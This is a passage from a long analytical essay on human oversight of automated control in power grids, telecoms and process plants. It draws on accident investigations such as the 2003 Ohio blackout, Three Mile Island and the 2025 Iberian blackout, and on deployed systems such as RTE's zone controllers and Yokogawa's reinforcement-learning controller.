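On 14 August 2003, a power failure in Ohio spread across eight US states and into Canada. It started in the network that FirstEnergy operated around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators used a computer system that collected measurements, let them switch equipment remotely, and sounded an alarm when something important changed. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The system still collected valid measurements and accepted commands, but it no longer alerted operators to changes, and it had no alarm to tell them that the alarm software had failed.

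| Time | Event | What happened in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nobody realises that the alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | A major power line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company phones at 14:32, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | The computer staff get automatic pages but don't tell the operators |
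| 15:05 | A first major line fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | The alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third major line fails | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms at 15:42 |
| 16:06 | The failure begins to spread rapidly beyond the area | |

All three lines had touched overgrown trees. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44%, so an operator watching the loads would not have expected it to fail. But each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines and lowered the voltage further.

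The operators had many clues that something was wrong. Pen recorders that charted the computer's data were drawing flat lines, much like the stuck level sensor in the water network, and the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Callers from a nuclear plant, neighbouring companies and FirstEnergy's own field staff reported problems. The operators checked these reports against their own outdated picture of the network and trusted the picture. This is easier to understand if the alarms had usually been reliable, because the operators would then have taken the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

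*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American electricity reliability body NERC, partly blamed the operators for not recognising that their alarms had failed, even though they had received no new ones since 14:14. That was a lot to expect, because people are poor at noticing that something has stopped happening. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when an alarm fails. A simple automatic check on the alarm software would have been a more dependable remedy than telling operators to pay more attention.

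FirstEnergy's computer staff would have understood that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, and its operators would have understood what it meant to run the grid without them, but neither group told the other until 15:42. The operators then decided against a complete restart, the only step that would have repaired the alarms, because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

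The other conditions for an intervention were mostly in place. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had an hour between the loss of the first line and the rapid spread of the blackout, and their remote controls worked. They had the authority to disconnect customers, and industry rules required them to do so in such an emergency, though they rarely had occasion to. Nobody outside the company could have done this for them. Neighbouring companies were trying to arrange cuts in long-distance power sales, but the Task Force calculated that stopping every sale unrelated to FirstEnergy would have relieved one critical line by only 4%. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the investigators' conclusion that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

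It is less certain that the operators would have done so. Cutting off part of a large city on a hot afternoon takes confidence as well as authority, and this crew never reached the point of deciding.

Working alarms might not have given an early warning of the falling voltage either. FirstEnergy accepted voltages down to 90% of the normal value and set its alarms at 92%, while most of its neighbours used a minimum of 95%. At one key point, the voltage was still 95.9% when the first line failed. The Task Force found the 90% limit inadequate for secure operation. FirstEnergy's predecessor, Ohio Edison, had used 95% in the 1990s. FirstEnergy's operators regarded the afternoon's voltages as typical for a warm summer day.

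### The Rogers outage of 2022

Engineers at the Canadian telecom company Rogers knew within minutes that their network had failed, but they couldn't reach the equipment they needed to repair. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet or telephone service on 8 July 2022, and many couldn't call the emergency services. The *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, an independent review for the country's telecom regulator, the CRTC, gives a detailed account but relies mainly on information from Rogers.

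Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some of the routers passed on. Routers exchange this information automatically, so it flooded the core routers, which had no overload protection and began to fail within two minutes.

Rogers engineers inspected and repaired equipment remotely through a network that depended on the same core. When the core failed, they lost access to the routers and to the error logs that would have explained the crash. Most of them also lost phone service, because their phones used Rogers's mobile network. The company had to send technicians to the sites and give staff SIM cards from its competitors so that they could talk to each other.

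Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage, which lasted roughly 26 hours. Rogers had made several changes that night, so it wasn't obvious which one to reverse, and staff first focused on the wrong one. Technicians also focused on the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the routers flooding them. At six in the morning, the chief technology officer warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks. Once the engineers knew the cause, they restored service methodically, limiting how fast phones could reconnect so that millions of them would not overload the network at once.

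The engineers first lost access to the equipment and information about its state, which made it harder for them to understand the failure. They don't appear to have lacked the authority or willingness to intervene. Better-trained engineers might have suspected the deleted filter sooner, but training alone would not have given them the error logs.

Rogers had also weakened a safeguard before the outage. It first rated the upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was "low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior colleagues. The reviewers considered this contrary to industry practice for a change of this kind. Five successes were also weak grounds for lowering the rating. Even if all the phases had been equally risky, a change with a 45% chance of failure would still have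 about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Because the phases differed, the earlier successes revealed little about the danger of deleting a filter.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, given its incident staff backup phones from other providers, and changed the risk algorithm. The reviewers also recommended wider incident drills. The first two measures deserve priority, because staff holding a drill while the network is working could easily fail to notice that everybody's phone depends on it.

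### Three Mile Island: a harmful intervention

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators could reach the controls but used them in a way that made the accident much worse. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

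About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. Within minutes, the operators cut them back. Their instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let that tank fill completely. Normally, a high level there meant the reactor had enough water. But with a valve stuck open at the top of the tank, the level could rise while the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anybody stopped the leak by closing a second valve, and about half of the reactor core eventually melted.

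The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. The operators had authority, working controls and the skill to use them, but they did not understand what was happening, partly because the control panel misled them about the valve and partly because their training had given them a rule that was wrong in this situation. More practice in applying that rule would only have made them quicker to cut the cooling.

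In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

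The operators had to leave the emergency pumps alone but step in where another automatic system had failed, because the automation couldn't close the stuck valve or the second valve behind it. To do both, they had to know where the water was going. People often use the accident to argue for keeping operators away from automatic safety systems, which is fair for the pumps but overlooks the valves.

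### Manual work after the attacks in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

Manual work was more successful after two cyberattacks. On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within several hours. The control systems took much longer to repair. About two months later, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team reported that the companies were still working under constraints.

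The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which had about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. It isolated its plants and ran many of them with more manual work. Its smelters largely kept producing, but output in the division that makes shaped aluminium products fell to about half its normal level in the first days. The BBC reported that some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way, but that many other lines had to stop.

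In both cases, staff quickly found out that something was wrong, unlike the operators in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The Ukrainian task was also fairly simple. Field crews close breakers at substations during ordinary maintenance, so they still had some practice despite automation. The recovery is good evidence that a company can do without remote control for a while if its equipment still has local controls and its staff know how to use them, but not that the staff could have replaced software that makes hundreds of complicated decisions an hour.

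Success also depended on having enough people. Suppose a company has to visit 30 substations and each visit takes 45 minutes, including travel. Ten crews finish in two and a quarter hours, but three crews need seven and a half. A company that automates its substations will probably keep fewer crews, because it no longer needs them on ordinary days, so the visits may take longer even if the remaining crews are as skilled as before. Staffing matters even more when an outage lasts weeks or months, because people have to run the plant by hand on every shift while others rebuild the computers. Retired workers returned to help Norsk Hydro, which is encouraging, but a company can't count on them being available in ten years.

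### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by people from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official summary of the panel's findings, describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. The causes are more technical than those of the earlier cases.

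The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and produces it when it carries little. Large coils called shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, and in Spain operators connected and disconnected these manually.

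In the half-hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains the operators' response in his lecture slides, *Iberian blackout* (2026). They reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines, reduced exports to France, and disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low. The swings died away, but the same steps left the lines more lightly loaded and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose.

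The operators followed a protocol that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed. The panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe the steps as successful against the oscillations and note that the voltage was still within its operating range afterwards. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), concludes that companies should check their established procedures for unintended consequences as the grid changes. As at Three Mile Island, the operators acted as they had been prepared to, but here the intervention solved the problem it was meant to solve and contributed to another.

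### Eighty-four seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe. To an operator, those readings would have looked like a grid returning to normal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, describes what happened next.

| Time | Event | Seconds since 12:32:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points | 0 |
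| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) | 76 |
| 12:33:17 | More wind and solar plants begin to disconnect (928 megawatts) | 77 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
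| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the grid collapses | 84 |

Most of the wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. When they reduced their output shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. The higher voltage caused automatic protection to disconnect plants, which then absorbed none, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. These automatic responses amplified the disturbance, whereas the heated tank's controller hid a disturbance by counteracting it. The panel also found that some plants' protection devices disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules required.

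Spain's operators still had equipment that could have helped, since only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel concluded that manual switching was too slow for the operators to connect the rest in time. An engineering expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain likewise judged human decisions and switching too slow for events of this speed.

This conclusion is hard to dispute, because only 19 seconds separated the first large disconnection from the second, and the collapse took another eight seconds after that. Even an operator who had reacted to the first rise in voltage would have had less than a minute before the transformer disconnected, far less than the 10 to 15 minutes that process plants typically allow. According to a section of the final report that the blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its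 reference value for 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's official incident scale, which requires more than 30.

Faster automation would have been necessary, but it would also have had to suit the type of failure. When the frequency fell, automatic systems disconnected customers, as designed. Bialek points out that this reduced the load on the lines again and raised the voltage further. Engineers had designed the scheme for a shortage of generation, and it made this different kind of failure worse. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and emergency schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage.

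### What operators could have done earlier

No operator could have stopped the collapse in its last minute, but people had made decisions about the grid's reserves throughout that morning and the day before. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the useful time to intervene was before the emergency began.

EPRI, a US electricity research institute, examines these earlier decisions in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and supplied some of the data. Both run power plants in Spain, and the panel had criticised the voltage support from some conventional plants, so they have a stake in how much attention falls on the grid's operators. According to Bialek, the Spanish regulator opened an investigation in April 2026 into both the grid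 company, Red Eléctrica, and power companies. EPRI's factual observations are useful, but its emphasis on the control room warrants some caution.

EPRI found that Red Eléctrica had chosen two generators to help control the voltage in the south-west on 28 April. One became unavailable the night before, and the company did not schedule a replacement. Fewer large generators were available to control the voltage than on any earlier day that year. Hydroelectric plants that could have started quickly had disconnected during the morning, and EPRI could not establish whether anybody tried to bring them back between 11:06 and 12:32. If the plants were able to help, the operators had up to 86 minutes to call on them.

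Meanwhile, the operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and changed the settings of a direct-current link twice, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Control rooms typically check whether the grid is secure with software that runs every five to fifteen minutes. At that pace, operators can make a dozen or more changes before they see an analysis of the first, so acting more often may leave them knowing less about the state of the grid.

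EPRI also argues that experience can mislead operators. Many developed their mental models on grids dominated by large rotating generators, which tend to give several early signs of trouble. Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect through electronic converters whose behaviour depends on software, and a grid with many of them can fail with less warning. Existing training simulators often cannot reproduce this behaviour. This problem differs from skill decay because an operator might remember everything from twenty years of practice and still be wrong about the present grid. An ordinary refresher would reinforce the old model.

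Some of the warning signs were recent. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes and exceeded 435 kilovolts. Two days later it fell about as far and as fast. EPRI warns that operators can grow used to such violations if nothing serious follows. EPRI doesn't show that this happened in Spain, but the risk is plausible for any crew that has got through several bad hours without an accident.

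Red Eléctrica understood at least one of the weaknesses but lacked the authority to correct it. UKERC reports that the company had already recognised that renewable plants needed to help control the voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve the change. Many of these plants could have done so, but the rules did not require it.

### Restarting the grid

The restoration was slower, and people had a much larger part in it. Operators rebuilt the Spanish grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco and by using hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, a procedure called a black start. Each of these plants first powers a small island of the grid, which operators enlarge and then connect to neighbouring islands.

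According to ENTSO-E's preliminary timeline (2025), operators re-energised a first line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the connection with Morocco at 13:04. In Portugal, two power plants black-started at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain reached Portugal at 18:36 and sped up restoration there. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that 99.95% of Spanish demand had been restored by 07:00.

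Operators restored two national grids in under sixteen hours, which was a considerable achievement, but much of the work did not go to plan. Power Magazine reports that attempts to build islands failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. Some plants had difficulty starting. Solar generation that nobody could control made the islands unstable. Voice communication also failed at local distribution companies and power plants, although the national grid companies' systems kept working. This was a smaller version of the problem at Rogers, because staff most needed to talk to each other when the power for ordinary communication was gone.

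Most of the six conditions held during the restoration. Everyone knew the grid was down. The operators had the authority to act and hours to try again. The connections to France and Morocco gave them a second way to restore an area if a black start failed. The weak points were communication, joint practice across companies, and equipment that did not start or could not be controlled. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint restoration training at least every three years, and voice communication that works for 24 hours without the public network.

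Three years is a long time between exercises for a skill of this kind. By the simple calculation from average fading rates, people keep little of their training gain after two years without practice. A joint exercise every three years can reveal faulty equipment and unclear responsibilities, but operators will probably need shorter exercises in between to remember the procedure.

The panel wanted less reliance on manual switching during a collapse but more human practice for restoration. Both recommendations follow from the time available in each case and fit Bainbridge's advice.

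### Software that misjudges the grid

The known causes of these accidents were stuck valves, stalled programs, cyberattacks, a deleted filter and conventional control equipment, not a controller that had learned its behaviour from data. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how often AI controllers will fail or what errors they will typically make. Some of the mechanisms should apply to AI controllers too, because they concern the people around the software. An operator who trusts a silent alarm system could also trust a silent AI monitor, and engineers could lose access to an AI controller if it ran on the network they needed to repair.

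A 2023 blackout in Brazil is closer to the problem of wrong AI advice. According to EPRI, the software meant to help operators judge the security of the grid relied on inaccurate models of wind, solar and similar plants, so the operators didn't know that they were running the grid with certain risks. When a faulty protection device caused one 500-kilovolt line to disconnect, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power. Unlike the operators in Ohio, those in Brazil had software that was running and producing results, and nothing on the screen would necessarily have looked wrong. They could have found the error only by comparing the models with how the plants actually behaved.

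Such comparisons are getting harder as small devices multiply. Many small solar installations disconnected themselves during a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025. Afterward, the grid's owner went door to door to collect records from thousands of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. An AI model trained on the grid company's own data would have lacked this information too. In cases like these, the company can't rely on its operators to know what the software has missed, because they have never seen it either.

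### Mechanisms without rates

Accident investigations provide strong evidence of how failures happen. From logs that record events to the second, investigators can establish that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped or that Spanish operators had no time to connect more reactors. One well-documented case proves that such a failure is possible, and engineers can then look for the same weakness elsewhere. For example, they can check whether anything alerts operators when the alarm software fails, or which network their repair staff's phones use.

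Investigators are less certain when they explain what people thought or what would have happened if those people had acted differently. They know the outcome, so a clue such as a flat line on a chart looks more obvious to them than it did to an operator with dozens of other things to watch. Companies under investigation also have reasons to stress some facts over others. ENTSO-E's panel avoided part of this problem by leaving liability to the national authorities.

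Accident reports cannot provide the missing recovery rates. Suppose operators at one company had to step in 1,000 times over several years and failed ten times, while operators at another had to step in 20 times and also failed ten times. The first company's recovery rate is 99% and the second's is 50%, but investigators would have ten accidents to study at each. Somebody would have to count the interventions that worked to tell the companies apart.

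Few people write up incidents that don't end in a blackout. ENTSO-E's panel investigates only incidents in the top two classes of the European scale, and the oscillations before the Iberian blackout met none of the scale's criteria. If the voltage had stayed down at 12:32, the operators' success in damping them would probably have attracted little attention outside the industry. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on the sudden voltage changes of 22 and 24 April either. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before August 2003, without causing a blackout.

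The missing cases may show that operators prevent far more accidents than the reports suggest, in which case a company that removed them would lose a protection it had never measured. Or they may show that on many days without an accident, a failure went unnoticed and did no harm only by luck. A company can find out which is closer to the truth only if it records ordinary interventions, including those that take an operator half a minute, as carefully as it records accidents.

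## Studies of automated control in working networks and plants

Some operating companies publish figures that include days when operators step in and nothing goes wrong. According to RTE's *Bilan sûreté 2024* (2025), the yearly safety report of France's transmission grid company, power flows on the main lines sometimes exceeded their limits in 2024, but outside of incidents RTE always corrected them within the time allowed. Staff get regular practice at this kind of problem, so the record is little evidence of how they would handle the rare failures that worried Bainbridge.

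### What runs without a person in late 2026

In electricity grids, software and local controllers handle the first seconds of almost every disturbance. When a power station fails, other plants and batteries automatically restore the balance between generation and consumption, and a second automatic control then corrects the remaining frequency error. Batteries provided 40 to 50% of the fastest-acting reserves France needed in early 2025, according to RTE (2025).

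Operators work on a slower timescale. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid company, describes an operator who must balance the grid despite wrong weather forecasts and sudden changes at power plants. Operators also choose which lines to switch and which plants should produce less. Some of these decisions have a deadline. In France, an overloaded 225- or 400-kilovolt line disconnects automatically after a few seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the size of the overload.

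Telecom networks automate even faster decisions. A third-generation mobile network adjusts each phone's transmission power 1,500 times a second, and routers automatically send traffic around a broken link. Software can also put lightly used cells to sleep at night to save electricity. People still plan upgrades and major configuration changes, and handle faults that software can't clear.

A large refinery has thousands of simple control loops, each holding one temperature, level or flow near its target. Many refineries add model predictive control, in which software uses a model of the plant to predict its behavior over the next minutes or hours and calculate the best series of adjustments. The software makes the first adjustment, then measures again and recalculates. Operators start and stop units, change products, and decide what to do about faulty equipment.

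Water companies use closed-loop control to fill reservoirs, dose chlorine and regulate the air supply in sewage treatment. Some also let software schedule their pumps. Human operators isolate burst mains, judge unusual water-quality readings and send out crews. Practice varies a great deal, and a small company may have little more than the level controller in the imaginary water network.

Software makes most decisions that take seconds, and people make most that take minutes or days. Newer systems are starting to make the slower decisions too, which still give operators much of their practice.

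### GridOptions: switching plans for a congested grid

European electricity markets largely ignore bottlenecks inside a pricing zone, so grid companies have to relieve them afterwards. They can pay power plants to change their output, or reroute power by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. Rerouting costs almost nothing, but good plans are hard to find. Eight substations with only 20 sensible arrangements each would have more than 25 billion combinations.

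The GridOptions tool searches these combinations for the Dutch grid company TenneT. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, it recommends switching actions to operators for the next day or later the same day. It calculates how power would flow under each plan, but it doesn't operate any switches. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission company has deployed in a control room. Viebahn works for TenneT and co-wrote both papers, so these are developers' accounts.

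*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the GridOptions tool showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. It also reports that the tool covered only eight substations and that its calculations took so long that operators could use it only for planning the next day.

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) has since addressed the search problem. Using TenneT data, it found the complete set of best compromises for a full day's switching, within a limited list of permitted arrangements. Its model checks whether any line would overheat after the loss of one piece of equipment. This is a "DC" model, a common simplification that leaves out voltage and reactive power. In 2025, Spanish operators reconnected lines to calm oscillations and helped push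 the voltage up, an effect that a model of this kind would not have warned them about.

An operator can stop GridOptions by ignoring it, which leaves the grid as it is, and then look for a plan by hand. Planning by hand is still routine in much of Europe. At both grid companies in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), operators choose switching plans from experience and expert judgement. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools of this type were still in test environments or gave only limited support in control rooms, and that their user interfaces were underdeveloped.

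The fallback is strong now because many operators learned to make plans before they had a tool. It could weaken even if the software doesn't change, because someone who joins a control room in 2030 and always chooses plans from a list may become good at comparing them without ever learning to make one.

### RTE's zone controllers

RTE has gone further on a different congestion problem by letting software act by itself. Wind and solar farms in rural areas can produce more power than the local 63- and 90-kilovolt lines can carry. In an example from RTE (2018), a zone consumes 2 megawatts (MW), its generators could produce 40 MW, and two lines can each carry 15 MW out of the zone.

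| Method | Generation with both lines working | Generation after one line fails | Generation lost with both lines working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | 17 MW | 17 MW | 23 MW |
| Automatic controller | 32 MW | 17 MW | 8 MW |
| Controller and battery | 40 MW | 40 MW | 0 MW |

A limit set in advance keeps the zone's exports to 15 MW, so that if one line fails, the other can carry them. An automatic controller lets the zone export 30 MW and cuts generation only when a line fails. A battery can absorb the surplus until it is full.

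With the new method, the operating company can no longer lose a line without anyone having to react. By the same arithmetic, the surviving line would have to carry twice its limit until the controller acts. The zone is safe only if the controller, its communication links and the generators all respond in time.

RTE calls its controllers NAZA, from the French for "new adaptive zone automata". According to Parisot's RTE presentation, *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025), they use model predictive control in a closed loop. Each controls an area of about ten substations and acts within seconds. Protection devices act faster, in milliseconds, while the central control room plans minutes to days ahead and gives the controllers their set points. An earlier research paper, *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018), proposed a predictive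 controller that combined batteries with cuts in generation.

RTE counted 18 controllers at the end of 2024. CRE's *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report from the French energy regulator, gives 15 for the same date, up from three at the end of 2022. CRE set targets of 10 more a year in 2025 and 2026 and 15 more a year in 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets them, it will have 35 to 38 controllers at the end of 2026 and 65 to 68 at the end of 2028.

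The energy lost to cuts in generation rose from about 230 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to about 375 in 2024, or 0.55% of wind and solar production. RTE attributes the rise to the rapid connection of new wind and solar farms and to areas where staff still set limits by hand in advance. The second reason is plausible given the worked example, but the totals don't show how much energy the controllers saved.

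CRE reports that small solar installations on low-voltage lines, most of which grid companies can't control remotely, grew from 5.5 to 11.5 gigawatts between 2021 and 2024. In some places, the plants that grid companies could control were no longer enough to relieve the congestion. CRE had raised the subject in 2022 and criticised both RTE and the distribution company Enedis for not preparing early enough. Enedis is also introducing Reflex, its own system for limiting generation, and CRE set a deadline of January 2026 for making Reflex compatible with RTE's system. An operator who sees a wind farm's output fall may therefore have to work out which company's software reduced it.

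The obvious fallback is to return to limits set in advance. In RTE's example, an operator who wanted to take the controller out of service on a windy day would first have to reduce generation from 32 to 17 MW. If the controller failed without warning, the operator would have to make that cut before a line failed. This is a good fallback by the standards of operational technology, because it is simple and loses only energy. But somebody has to know the right limit for each zone, and staff will calculate fewer of these limits as the controllers spread.

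RTE also has much older automation that rarely acts. Two controllers in western and northern France can disconnect some customers to prevent a voltage collapse. They last armed in March 2020, so an operator who joined after that month had not seen either armed in a real emergency by the end of 2024.

### What "autonomous" means in telecom networks

Telecom companies describe their progress in automation with a scale from TM Forum, an industry association. The scale distinguishes five tasks: carrying out actions, gathering information, analyzing it, making decisions, and "intent", which means turning the company's goals into instructions for the network.

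- At level 0, people do all the work.
- At level 1, software carries out some actions.
- At level 2, software carries out the actions and shares the gathering of information.
- At level 3, software gathers the information and shares the analysis and decisions with people.
- At level 4, software analyses and decides, and people share responsibility for the intent.
- At level 5, software does everything in every situation.

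The first four kinds of work closely match the stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. Between level 2 and level 4, the choice of actions passes to the automation, and laboratory experiments suggest that failures begin to do more harm at that point. China Mobile, the world's largest mobile company by number of customers, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025.

A level describes a task better than it describes a company. Suppose a company rates nine routine tasks at level 4 and recovery from a core network failure at level 1. Its average is 3.7, although people still do nearly all the work when the core network fails, which is when customers need them most. The levels also describe what software is supposed to do, not how often it succeeds or whether staff could do its work. Vendors and operating companies use the levels in marketing, so a claim to be "level 4" should come with a list of the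 tasks it covers.

Automated functions measure and change different things depending on the task. Energy-saving software, for example, measures the traffic in each cell and switches radio equipment off and on. Such products commonly have a mode in which the software only proposes changes, and engineers can return to that mode or restore earlier settings. Stopping the software doesn't necessarily undo its changes. If it fails overnight while half the cells are switched off, someone has to switch them back on before the morning traffic arrives.

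*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza and colleagues, 2018), by Facebook engineers, reports how often automatic repair had to pass a fault to a person, a kind of count that the levels do not include. People had to handle one in 397 faults in the switches that connect individual racks of servers, but one in four faults in core devices, on which most of the network depends. The study covered networks inside and between data centres. A phone company could count the same thing, though its figures could differ.

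### A learned controller in a chemical plant

In March 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and chemical maker JSR announced that AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Before controlling the real plant, the AI had learned on a simulated one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that score well.

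The controller operated a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. It read measurements from the column and adjusted valves to keep the liquid at a suitable level and maximise the use of waste heat. According to the companies, conventional control had not achieved this, so experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand.

ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Yokogawa stated that the controller had worked through a year of changing weather and reduced steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were working at a gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. These are claims from the vendor and its customers. They show that learned control has moved beyond a single trial, but only in selected parts of plants.

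The controller works through the plant's ordinary control system, where an operator can normally take a valve out of automatic control and set it by hand. The fallback for advanced software in most of a chemical plant is a simpler automatic loop, but in this column, according to the companies, it was the judgement of experienced people. The AI took over the work that had kept that judgement in practice. By late 2026, staff who had not set those valves since the adoption in 2023 would have gone more than three years without practice, far beyond the point at which estimates based on average rates of skill loss give any reason for confidence that they could still do it well.

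### The four systems compared

| System | What it measures or calculates | What it changes | How a person stops it | What happens then | What the published figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Forecast power flows | Nothing directly | Ignores the advice | The operator looks for a plan by hand | Congestion reduced |
| RTE's zone controllers | Power flows in about ten substations | Output of wind and solar farms | Would first have to lower generation to a safe limit | The zone loses more energy | Controllers installed, energy lost |
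| Automated telecom functions | Depends on the task, such as traffic in each cell | Settings, routes, sleeping cells | Returns to proposals only, or restores old settings | The last changes may stay in place | Levels reached |
| Yokogawa's controller | Conditions in a distillation column | Valves | Takes the valves out of automatic control | Staff set the valves by hand | Days of running, steam saved |

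None of the published figures in the last column is a count of overrides, so they can't show whether people rarely stop these systems because the software works well or because stopping it is awkward. They also can't show how often intervening improved the outcome.

Operators who distrust a predictive controller may override it without switching it off, by narrowing its limits until it can hardly move a valve. Control engineers call this clamping. A log of the controller's running time would still show it working normally. To know how much its operators trust the software, a company has to record changes to these limits as well as when someone turns the controller off.

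### How operators' understanding changed

The best evidence on how automation changes operators' knowledge comes from researchers who watched and interviewed them at work. Most of it is older than the systems in the table. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp and paper mills that moved operators from the factory floor into computerised control rooms. Operators who had judged the process partly by its look, feel and smell now had to reason from numbers on a screen, and some felt cut off from what they were controlling.

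Zuboff concluded that operators needed a different kind of knowledge, and that the computers could help them build it if managers let them explore the data. Her interviews are good evidence of how work changed and how people experienced it, but they don't measure whether the same operators became better or worse at handling a failure.

Refinery operators had a related problem with model predictive control, because they had to understand the controller as well as the plant. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC Elucidator*, found that the usual displays gave operators poor support for monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems and adjusting it. Such a controller moves many valves together to serve several goals, so an operator can understand every valve and still not see why the controller closed one. The team designed displays to make the reasons for the controller's actions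 easier to follow.

In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) observed control rooms at two nuclear plants during normal running and found that operators were more active than theory might suggest. The operators' main difficulty was picking out what mattered from many changes and alarms, rather than waiting for a faint signal on a quiet screen. They invented ways to do this, such as making an important reading stand out. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display may therefore fit a busy control room poorly, though it could still fit a small waterworks at night.

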